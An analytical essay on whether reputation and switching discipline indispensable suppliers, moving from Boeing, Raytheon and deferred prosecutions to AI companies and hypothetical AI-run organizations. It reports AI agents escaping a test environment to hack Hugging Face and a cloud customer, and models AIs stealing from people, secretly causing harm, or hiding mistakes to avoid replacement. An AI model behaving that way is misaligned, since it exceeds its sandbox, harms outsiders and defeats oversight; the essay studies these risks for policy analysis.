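In 1998 the Air Force awarded Boeing 19 of 28 satellite launches and gave the rest to Lockheed Martin. It later discovered that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents during the competition. In July 2003 it suspended the three Boeing units that handled rocket launches. Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension* reports that the Air Force also moved seven of Boeing's launches to Lockheed, along with three more that Boeing could otherwise have won. The Los Angeles Times'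 *Boeing’s Misconduct Is Detailed in Memo* puts the value of the lost work at about $1 billion.

Within ten weeks the Air Force had waived the suspension twice. In August it extended a contract for the Delta II rocket, which launched GPS satellites. In September it hired Boeing to launch a spy satellite from the West Coast, because Lockheed had no launch pad there (The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003)). Yet in December it treated Boeing as ineligible to launch another spy satellite, this one from Florida, and gave the job to Lockheed without a competition, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Officials announce EELV contract award* (2003). The main difference between the two spy satellite launches was whether Lockheed could do the work.

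The Air Force also said it would help Lockheed build a $220 million launch pad on the West Coast, so that the Air Force would not have to depend on Boeing there. Few customers can afford to help create an alternative to their supplier.

Officials expected Boeing's suspension to last 60 to 90 days, but it lasted 20 months, a record for a major defense contractor. It ended in March 2005, after Boeing had changed its procedures and accepted a retired general as an outside compliance officer. The Air Force also needed Boeing back whether or not it had reformed. Peter Teets, the acting Air Force secretary, said it was "imperative that we have two proven launch systems", according to FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*.

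By then Boeing was in trouble over a second affair. Its chief financial officer, Michael Sears, had recruited Darleen Druyun, the Air Force's top career procurement official, while she was responsible for dozens of Boeing contracts. Both pleaded guilty and went to prison, and the government canceled a $23 billion deal to lease Boeing refueling tankers. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $615 million to settle both affairs and would face no criminal charges if it kept to the terms (Justice Department, *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations*). Boeing won a new tanker contract in 2011.

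The competition that had made it possible to punish Boeing ended in December 2006, when Boeing and Lockheed combined their government launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance. Lockheed also dropped its lawsuit over the documents. The Air Force then depended on that one company to launch most of its large satellites until it approved SpaceX as a competitor in 2015.

### Raytheon's inflated prices

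When only one company can make a weapon, the government has no rival bids to compare. A 1962 law therefore requires the company to give negotiators truthful data about its costs. Suppose a missile costs $100 to make and both sides agree on a 10 percent profit, so the price should be $110. If the company claims the missile costs $120, the price rises to $132, and its profit is $32 instead of $10.

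Raytheon, a subsidiary of RTX, admitted in October 2024 that it had given the government false pricing information and overcharged it by $111 million on two contracts, one for Patriot missile systems and one for a radar. It also admitted bribing a Qatari military official to win business. It agreed to pay more than $950 million, including $428 million to settle civil claims over contracts negotiated between 2009 and 2020, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing*. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charges for three years, during which Raytheon had to employ an independent monitor.

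For the Patriot and radar contracts, Raytheon repaid the $111 million and paid a $147 million penalty, for a total of $258 million. A company facing that bill would still expect to profit from the fraud if it thought its chance of having to pay was below 43 percent. The whole $950 million was a little over 1 percent of RTX's 2024 revenue.

The Justice Department referred the case to Defense Department officials for possible debarment. A company that settles can still be debarred, because under current rules a deferred prosecution can count as a conviction. But the government kept buying from Raytheon. In the summer of 2025 the company won a $3.5 billion contract for AMRAAM air-to-air missiles, which no other company makes, and that September the Army awarded it about $5 billion for Coyote interceptors, which shoot down drones. Wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had increased demand for missiles,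 so Raytheon might have won even more work without the fraud, but any such loss is too small to see.

### Too big to jail

In Raytheon's case, the government was the customer, the victim and the prosecutor. But prosecutors also settle with large companies that sell little to the government, as the law professor Brandon Garrett described in *Too Big to Jail* (2014). Some of these settlements are deferred prosecution agreements like Raytheon's, and others are non-prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors usually file no charges. Garrett argued that prosecutors settle partly because they fear that a conviction could destroy a company, as an indictment helped destroy Arthur Andersen. In about two-thirds of the 2001–2012 agreements he collected, prosecutors charged none of the company's employees.

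The British bank HSBC became the standard example of a bank considered too big to prosecute. In 2012 it admitted failing to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through it, and paid $1.9 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement. A few months later, Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might harm the economy. He later said that no bank was too big to prosecute.

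Suppose a prosecutor thinks a conviction has a 5 percent chance of destroying a firm. If the firm's collapse would cost workers, customers and others $1 billion, the expected harm is $50 million, which the prosecutor may accept in order to enforce the law. If the collapse would cost them $100 billion, the expected harm is $5 billion, and the prosecutor will probably settle, which gives firms another reason to become indispensable.

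Critics doubt that convictions are so dangerous. In a 2013 article, the lawyer Gabriel Markoff examined public companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Prosecutors may have charged only companies they expected to survive, so his finding doesn't prove that HSBC would have survived a conviction. But Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in 2014 to helping Americans evade taxes, and it lasted another nine years before collapsing for other reasons.

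The fear of what a conviction would do to a firm is even less convincing for defense contractors, because officials can choose not to debar a convicted firm, or can debar only one division. The danger is greater in health care, where certain convictions automatically exclude a company from Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. When Pfizer settled a fraud case over its marketing of drugs in 2009, prosecutors let a subsidiary plead guilty, and Pfizer kept its access to the program.

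### Do settlements reform companies?

Defenders of settlements point out that innocent employees can lose their jobs if their company is convicted. If the conviction removes one of two bidders for a weapon, taxpayers will also pay more for years. A settlement, unlike a fine alone, can put a monitor inside the company with access to its staff and files.

The German engineering company Siemens is a favorite example of reform. In 2008 it admitted to paying bribes around the world, but in the US it pleaded guilty to charges of false accounts and poor financial controls, not bribery. The US government let it remain a contractor. Siemens replaced most of its top managers, hired hundreds of compliance staff and accepted a monitor. But it also paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities, so the monitor may not deserve most of the credit for the reform. Outsiders can seldom check, because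 monitors' reports are usually confidential.

Many companies do get into trouble again. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that between 10 and 20 percent of major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had already reached one with the Justice Department. Some of these later settlements cover conduct from before the first one, so they don't show a relapse. HSBC signed another deferred prosecution agreement in January 2018, weeks after its first expired, over currency trades made in 2010 and 2011, before the first agreement. Boeing is a clearer failure, since prosecutors found that it had broken its 2021 agreement over the 737 MAX.

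These figures cannot show whether convictions would have worked better. Large companies are more likely to appear twice because they do more business, and nobody knows how many of them would have offended again after a conviction.

Prosecuting the people responsible avoids much of this dilemma. The Air Force could still buy from Boeing while Sears was in prison, and other executives had a reason not to copy him. But the Druyun affair was unusually simple, because it was a private arrangement between two people. When a company inflates its costs over several years, dozens of employees may each handle part of the figures, and prosecutors have to prove what each defendant knew.

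## Can customers of today's AI companies leave after a scandal?

The Air Force could take launches away from Boeing because Lockheed could fly most of them. Customers of AI companies have more choice than the Air Force did. The leading suppliers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), and Google (Gemini). On October 28, 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among all models. By November 17, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

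Falling prices give customers another reason to switch suppliers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a customer whose supplier is six months behind pays about 3.6 times as much as necessary for the same result.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib say they expect this competition to last. They point out that OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. Models that anyone can download tend to trail the leaders by about six months, so a customer who left every leading company for one of these would lose roughly half a year of progress. Goldstein and Salib also think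 network effects are weak. Companies now improve their models mainly by having them practice on problems with checkable answers, which requires little data from users, and people can leave ChatGPT without losing contact with friends.

### How many customers use more than one supplier?

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026.

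| | Used in the past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% |

The AI assistant market has a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of about 0.41, measured by which assistant people mainly use. At that level of concentration, von Meyerinck and colleagues' estimates imply that a sued retailer loses no visits. But switching assistants is easier than driving to another restaurant, because most ChatGPT users already have a second assistant on their phone. Four in five people in Zou's survey had tried more than one assistant, and about 43 percent relied on different assistants for different tasks.

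Software developers switch even more easily. Many use OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to models from many companies. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that apps there often used several models at once and that new models reached a stable level of use within weeks.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models, which customers cannot download, handled about 80 percent of the text on the same marketplace, OpenRouter, in mid-2025. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (pieces of words), compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American companies handled only 23 percent. Their total use still rose, so open models mostly grew faster rather than taking work from them. OpenRouter's customers are unusually mobile, since they chose a service built for switching. Even there, *State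 of AI* (2026) found that overall demand responded little to price, because businesses with important tasks would pay more for quality and reliability.

### What holds customers in place

An AI assistant collects a user's past conversations, preferences and files, and switching is harder because a new assistant starts without them. Competitors can lower this barrier. By March 2026, Anthropic had released a feature for importing memories into Claude.

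Businesses face larger switching costs, because they build a model into their own software and have to test any replacement. Suppose a company pays $50,000 a month for a model and would have to spend $150,000 on engineers' time to switch. If a rival is 30 percent cheaper, the company saves $15,000 a month and recovers the cost of switching in ten months. If the rival charges the same, a company that leaves because it disapproves of its supplier does not recover the $150,000 through lower fees.

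The survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many paying customers might leave. It asked 69 ChatGPT subscribers what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. Thirty would keep their plan, 15 would choose a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. If they all did as they said, OpenAI would lose about 35 percent of them. Fewer would probably leave in practice, as happened at Wells Fargo. A price rise also costs every subscriber money, which most scandals do not.

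AI companies may find it harder to leave their suppliers than their own customers do. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the US Senate in June 2026 that OpenAI's contracts for computing power include $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). Goldstein and Salib agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than the market for models. A customer who switches AI companies may also still be paying the same cloud company indirectly. Amazon, for example, rents servers to OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic.

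### The Pentagon changes suppliers

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how the department threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would end its federal contracts and stop other government contractors from working with it.

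*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites a February 13 news report about a feud over the military's use of Claude. Two weeks later Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). By March 6 the department had announced the label, effective immediately. With another supplier ready, the department could break with Anthropic in three weeks, which the Air Force could never fully do with Boeing.

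But the department dropped Anthropic for setting limits on how the military could use its product, not for cheating the government. A buyer that can easily leave has power over a supplier and may use that power to demand things that other people consider misconduct.

Losing the contract did little visible damage to Anthropic. It was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, to roughly $11.6 billion. The label put much more business at risk than the loss of the contract did, because so many large companies work for the government, but any customers it drove away were too few to stop that growth.

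### A boycott of ChatGPT

Many consumers took Anthropic's side. On February 28, the day after OpenAI announced its deal, about four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app as on the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775 percent. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports these figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower.

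Yet the number of Americans using the ChatGPT app each day fell only 2 percent from the previous week. Visits to the website fell 17 percent that Sunday, though part of this may have been the usual weekend dip. App store rankings mostly reflect new downloads, so they can exaggerate a shift like this. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 percent.

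As with #DeleteUber, most people stayed. In Zou's survey three months later, ChatGPT was still the main assistant for more than half of users.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The evaluation group METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the agents also breached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI hired outside security experts and asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to assess how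 the models behaved.

OpenAI's revenue grew faster after the break-in than before. The table combines figures from Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Q2 revenue rose 18% sequentially to $6.7 billion* and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies calculate revenue differently, so their growth is easier to compare than their totals.

| Revenue | OpenAI | Growth on previous quarter | Anthropic | Growth on previous quarter |
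|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2026 | $6.7 billion | 18% | about $11.6 billion | more than 140% |
| July–September 2026 | $10 billion | nearly 50% | about $17 billion | about 47% |

OpenAI had been growing much more slowly than Anthropic but caught up with it in the quarter of the break-in. OpenAI credited new products, including its GPT-5.6 models and the coding tool Codex, and it had also cut prices. Some customers may have left over the break-in, but the gains from new products and lower prices were larger than any such losses.

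OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. At the end of November it was about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent less than the company had expected, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The poor reception of GPT-6.2 was partly to blame, but that model came out in mid-November, so it cannot explain why revenue was flat in October. Google had also released several new models that autumn. No published figures separate the effect of the break-in from these other causes. Repeating Zou's survey, which took place a month before the break-in, would show whether people have changed their main assistant, but not why.

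The direct cost to OpenAI was small. It used 3 million hours of chip time investigating, which experts valued at $4 million to $15 million, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). A middle estimate of $7 million equals about an hour and a half of OpenAI's revenue that quarter. OpenAI also said it was deliberately slowing its research to improve security, which may have cost it more.

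Customers had two reasons not to leave. The agents had attacked other companies, so ChatGPT subscribers had little reason to expect worse service. Switching might not have avoided the problem either, since Anthropic checked its own records and found three cases of its AI doing something similar. Smokers disgusted with Philip Morris had faced the same difficulty.

Investors may have more power over OpenAI than its customers. The company had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and expected to use up $45 billion of cash over the year. By December it was struggling to raise $20 billion, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought. It reportedly still had $130 billion, enough to cover nearly three years of cash use at that rate. Investors probably hesitated more because of slow growth than because of the break-in, but a company that needs their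 money has to persuade them that its next scandal will not ruin it.

### Why did Character.AI fail?

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. Families had sued the company over the deaths of minors who used its service, so the people harmed were its own customers.

The lawsuits are the obvious explanation, but Character.AI also had other problems. Google hired its founders and licensed its technology in August 2024. In November 2025, under pressure from parents and politicians, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, which turned away many young users whatever they thought of the scandal. Larger companies also offered chatbots that could play a character. The available evidence does not show how much each of these factors contributed.

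Parents have also sued OpenAI over the death of a teenager who used ChatGPT. That kind of lawsuit threatened OpenAI much less than Character.AI because OpenAI had many other products and far more money. Character.AI also had few business customers who would have suffered if it had closed.

Even so, the service may continue after the company is gone. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform at auction, about 3 percent of its former valuation. If the court approves the sale, the new owner will keep the service running and receive adult users' data.

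### Would a government rescue an AI company?

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the company's financing. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, walked the idea back and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a bailout. Altman said OpenAI had discussed government loan guarantees for chip factories, but not for data centers.

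Leicht thinks OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail, even if no rescue ever comes, because lenders and partners feel safer signing large deals and politicians hesitate to withdraw their support for the industry. An implicit guarantee reassures a bank's lenders in the same way.

He doubts the government would step in. It rescued carmakers in 2008 and 2009 partly because they employed so many people in politically important states, while OpenAI has relatively few employees, most of them in California. Other companies could take over OpenAI's data centers and staff. A bailout would also be unpopular because AI itself is unpopular. The US did rescue the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 for its military value, and AI companies could make a similar case. But if OpenAI collapsed because its revenue fell short, critics would question how important its technology is.

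Myers West told the Senate that a bailout was arguably already under way. She worries about how closely AI companies depend on one another's spending. The four computing contracts listed earlier total $610 billion, or about 12 years of OpenAI's revenue at the November rate. If OpenAI could not pay, its users could move to Claude or Gemini within days, but Oracle would struggle to find another buyer for $300 billion of computing. OpenAI may therefore be harder to replace as a customer than as a supplier. When news of OpenAI's stalled revenue came out on December 4, CoreWeave's shares fell 12 percent.

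Schneier and Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the best models are nearly interchangeable and may never earn a lasting profit, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are too valuable to the public to disappear. They propose that the government take over the companies if they fail, without protecting their executives or investors. This would preserve some discipline, since the owners would still lose their money. But if the models are interchangeable, the public needs at least one good supplier rather than any particular one, which weakens the case for saving both companies.

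Investors do not seem to be counting on a rescue. If they were, OpenAI would have had less trouble raising money in December.

### Could some market power help?

Goldstein and Salib argue that AI companies need some market power as an incentive to innovate. If a company can earn high profits for a few months before cheaper rivals catch up, it has a reason to spend heavily on a better model, and it soon has to do so again. They would therefore not intervene in the market for now, even if it turned out to be a natural monopoly.

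Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which competition leaves four giant AI companies with profit margins of only 1 percent. Their argument is about innovation, but high profits might also make a company more honest, as Klein and Leffler proposed. With a margin of 1 percent and a discount factor of 0.9, each company's later profits are worth 9 percent of one year's revenue. If half of all misconduct comes to light and a third of customers then leave for good, a company that cheats expects to lose only 1.5 percent of a year's revenue. At a margin of 10 percent, it would expect to lose 15 percent.

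The higher margin helps only while customers can leave. If the company earned that margin by locking customers in, and only 3 percent left after a scandal, the expected loss would fall back to 1.35 percent.

### Lawsuits and regulators

Hugging Face and the other companies that OpenAI's agents attacked could not hurt OpenAI much by taking their business elsewhere, but governments have acted. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December.

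The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3 percent would be about $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, which could hurt the company far more than a fine, as the grounding of the 737 MAX did to Boeing. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so may not cover what happens during a company's internal tests.

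The EU has rules for technology suppliers that banks cannot easily replace. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports an important function, and it puts the most critical suppliers under direct supervision. The first list of these critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

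Supervisors can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. A supplier that obstructs them faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for at most six months, a total of less than two days' revenue. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the supplier. That threat is credible only if the banks can switch to another supplier, which is one reason the law requires them to plan their exit.

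Britain began a similar system in January 2025, but it covers only the companies the Treasury chooses. A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not chosen any. Both systems aim to keep financial services running, so their supervisors would have little reason to act against a supplier that served banks reliably while harming other people.

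## Would indispensable AI-run organizations escape reputational checks?

In an AI-run organization, AI systems would make most decisions with little human direction. Such an organization might handle a country's card payments or run its ports, and become indispensable because nobody could replace it quickly at a bearable cost. No country yet depends on one. People still run the leading AI companies, and customers can switch between them within days. Predictions about how an indispensable AI-run organization would behave therefore rest on models, analogies and guesses.

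In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson expects law and competition to push many suppliers to make their AIs behave well, because the best AIs in each field will have "many similarly able competitors". When an AI misbehaves, he argues, most of the harm falls on the organization that made it and the customers who use it, so both have a reason to test it. He accepts that firms sometimes pollute, or cheat customers in ways the customers cannot see, but thinks such cases are rare. If a failure could hurt outsiders more than the organization, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

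Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at Epoch AI, makes a related argument about AIs with goals nobody wanted them to have. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he imagines an AI of roughly human ability whose only goal is making paperclips. Stealing could get it switched off, which would stop it making paperclips. If the law let it own property and trade, it could instead earn money and buy them. Barnett thinks most such AIs would do better through lawful trade than through force or fraud.

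These arguments show that reputation will restrain an AI-run organization only if four conditions hold. People must find out about the harm, the victims or their allies must be able to leave, the organization must lose more from their departure than it gained from the harm, and it must care about its future. Being indispensable mainly undermines the ability to leave. It also weakens Barnett's argument, because people cannot easily switch off an AI that runs their water supply.

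### Would people find out?

Hanson acknowledges that an AI whose owners cannot follow its work may be freer to use its powers for its own benefit, as human managers sometimes do. He adds that economic research does not support the idea that this problem grows with the gap in intelligence between the AI and its owners.

A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* objected that harm that might go undetected can be profitable even when the law is sensible. In the commenter's example, an AI could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Even if it would lose everything when caught, its expected wealth would be 1.2 times its current wealth. The threat of total loss would deter it only if the chance of getting caught were above 50 percent.

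In several earlier cases, employees helped expose the problem. Wells Fargo's staff talked to reporters, and Boeing's workers filed hundreds of internal reports about false stamps. An AI-run organization with few employees would have fewer people who might do this. But it could keep a complete record of its decisions, and inspectors could question several copies of the same AI separately. Both effects are conjecture, and the records would help only if the organization could not alter them.

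Investigators may also struggle to identify which AI was responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' AIs to speed up a slow internet connection. The AIs end up using a defense contractor's network without permission. By the time anyone investigates, some of them no longer exist and the rest deny responsibility.

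A large organization has a known name and owner, so victims would at least know whom to blame. But the organization could say it had replaced the AI at fault, and outsiders might not be able to tell whether the new one had the same goals.

### Could the victims leave?

AI might make it easier for customers to switch firms. A shop's AI agent could compare suppliers every night, transfer the shop's records and negotiate a new contract. This could remove much of the trouble that discouraged Wells Fargo's customers from moving their accounts.

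That is also conjecture, and *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) suggests a limit. It shows how online platforms and sellers, each pursuing its own profit, can jointly exploit the weaknesses of AI shopping agents without communicating. A customer might then trust an agent that other companies have learned to manipulate.

Even a perfect agent cannot switch suppliers if there is only one. Leaving could also become more expensive as people lose skills. If a hospital hands its billing to an AI-run company and its billing staff find other jobs, it will have to hire and train people before it can take the work back. A rival AI could do the billing instead, but only if it had the necessary records and licenses. Nobody has measured how quickly such skills would disappear.

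*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models organizations that buy AI systems. In the model, buyers with high switching costs can do little about the problems they discover. The seller therefore has less reason to prevent those problems, and closer monitoring is a poor substitute for being able to switch.

Arbel and colleagues point out that markets can discipline AIs only where people choose whom they deal with. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle made no such choice, nor did the victim of a faked video. They would need the organization's customers to leave on their behalf, and the evidence on pollution suggests that customers seldom do. The many competitors Hanson describes would not solve this problem.

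### Would a monopolist look after its captives?

People who cannot leave may still have some protection, because they are worth more to whoever exploits them if they are productive than if they are ruined. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models this idea with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson then removes people's defenses one at a time.

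At first, a government can punish theft, but the threat is credible only if punishment costs people less than tolerating the theft. Suppose an AI can buy zinc or steal it, and the theft would do $10 million of harm. If punishing the theft would cost $6 million, people would do it, so the AI will buy the zinc. If it would cost $15 million, they wouldn't, so the AI will steal it.

In the next version, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. Suppose the AI can steal 100 this year, but people then move production away, leaving it only 10 to steal in each later year. If it takes only 40 a year, which Thompson calls skimming, they stay. The table shows what each policy is worth to the AI.

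| Weight on income a year ahead | Steal everything | Take 40 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 |

The AI skims rather than steals if it is patient enough, which means δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where δ is its discount factor, S is what it can steal in the first year, s is what it can steal in each later year, and T is what it can skim each year. With these numbers, δ must be at least 0.67.

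Thompson then considers an AI without rivals. People are now trapped, but if the AI takes everything, they have less reason to produce zinc the next year. The AI therefore has what the economist Mancur Olson called an "encompassing interest" in its subjects' output. The same inequality applies, with T now a yearly tax. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because a digital mind has no natural lifespan. It might even commit to a fixed tax rate to encourage production.

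In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in people's future output. People respond by producing only what they need for themselves, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance and wait. Suppose trade is worth 80 to the AI and using its time elsewhere is worth 60. The AI will pay if it values zinc delivered later at least three-quarters as much as zinc now, and will otherwise ignore people.

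Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. This is the best reply to the fear that an indispensable organization would have no reason to restrain itself, but it relies on some generous assumptions.

The model assumes that output falls sharply after a theft, but people who must work to eat may not be able to cut back that far. If the AI could still take 35 a year from them, stealing would be worth 415 at a weight of 0.9, and even the patient AI would steal. Thompson also treats humanity as a single decision-maker. Withholding work is effective only if nearly everyone joins in, and each person would earn more by working while the others refused.

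### What if human work stops mattering?

An encompassing interest lasts only while the AI benefits from what people produce. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs take over these roles, people can lose influence without an AI revolt. For example, a government that collects most of its taxes from AI-run companies has less reason to keep its citizens productive or content.

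Suppose that, in Thompson's model, the land and power plants people own are still worth 100 to the AI, but a tax on their work brings in only 5 a year. If the AI could get nothing more from people after seizing everything, it would hold back only if it valued income a year from now at 95% or more of the same income today.

Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI might do people a lot of harm, and suggests that they could pay it to do less. The commenter who proposed the pandemic example thought such a deal would be extortion. Once people had paid, the same AI or another one could repeat the threat.

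The law professor Peter Salib expects people to stay useful for longer than many fear. In Daniel Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib describes a tax lawyer who charges $2,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She could earn $1,000 from clients in that time, so she saves $700 by paying a slower preparer $300. An AI that was better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason. Filan objects that the wages might be too low to live on, or that explaining a task to a person might cost more than the work is worth, and Salib agrees that both could happen.

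In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger Guive makes an argument that does not depend on human work. He argues that AIs that own property would respect other people's property for fear that their own would be taken next. He notes that the other 49 American states could seize Alaska's wealth of roughly $1 trillion, but nobody would feel that their property was safe afterward. His argument fails if one AI becomes more powerful than everyone else together, if AIs coordinate far better than people can, or if AIs agree to respect only one another's property. Respect for property also offers little to people who own nothing, and it would not stop an organization from legally overcharging its customers.

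### Contracts instead of reputation

Salib would rather rely on enforceable contracts than on reputation. He grants that reputation matters a lot in ordinary trade, since most disputes are too small to take to court, but he thinks it works best when combined with law. Someone who buys a $6,000 home battery from an unknown seller on Amazon can check the seller's ratings and also sue if the battery never arrives. He says in Filan's interview that without law, reputation tends to sustain trade only in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly.

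Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to enforce it. But a court could enforce an ordinary bargain, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer cure. Each bargain would leave both sides better off, and the prospect of many more would give them more to gain from peace than from war.

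The prospect of trade has to be open-ended, however. Salib concedes that if both sides can foresee a date when trade will stop benefiting them, they have a reason to fight now. In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm with a known closing date cheats early for much the same reason. Goldstein is more pessimistic in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* He argues that people will find it hard to measure an AI's abilities and that neither side may be able to make promises the other can trust.

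A customer can enforce a contract without leaving, which gives contracts one clear advantage over reputation when an organization is indispensable. The court still needs property it can seize, however. Arbel and colleagues would require AIs to do business through registered companies that have human owners and hold their own property. A court could then seize the money that pays for the AIs' computing power, so the AIs would have a reason to obey the law. But if the company were indispensable, taking away its computing power would also cut off its customers.

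### What would the organization lose?

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an AI agent that can use up its good reputation in one profitable fraud and then return to the market under a new identity. If new identities are easy to get, the loss is only temporary, and reputation may not restrain the agent. This is a bigger danger with small, anonymous traders than with an indispensable organization, whose customers stay even when they know who cheated them.

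Keeping a longer record of an AI's conduct is not always better. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the question of whether markets should permanently blacklist an AI that breaks a contract, perhaps by accident. It also cites research in which buyers concentrate on a few agents with long, favorable records, even when this is inefficient. Reputation could therefore help make an organization indispensable.

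Blame may also spread to competitors, as it did after the Wells Fargo scandal. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that customers often know an industry's reputation better than the quality of any one product, which gives each firm less reason to take care. If several AI-run organizations used the same model, customers would be right to distrust them all, and switching among them would achieve little.

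How much an AI-run organization would care about its future is even less certain. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a web supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people evolved a sense of honor because a good reputation brought them future deals, and that an AI might never acquire that sense. It also argues that a superintelligence nobody could punish would have no practical reason to keep its word. According to the supplement, weaker AIs may keep their promises, but a more capable successor might not feel bound by them.

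Replacing AIs with newer ones could matter well before superintelligence. An AI whose owner plans to replace it next year has little future of its own to protect, but it may still protect the organization's future if its training gave it that goal.

Human managers can lose their jobs or go to prison. An AI manager can't be imprisoned, and replacing it is a punishment only if it acts to avoid replacement, which would also give it a reason to hide its mistakes. The human owners could still be fined or prosecuted, although they might not know what the AI had done. An AI would not be seeking a personal bonus, but it is unclear whether it would cheat less than Wells Fargo's employees did if it had the same sales targets.

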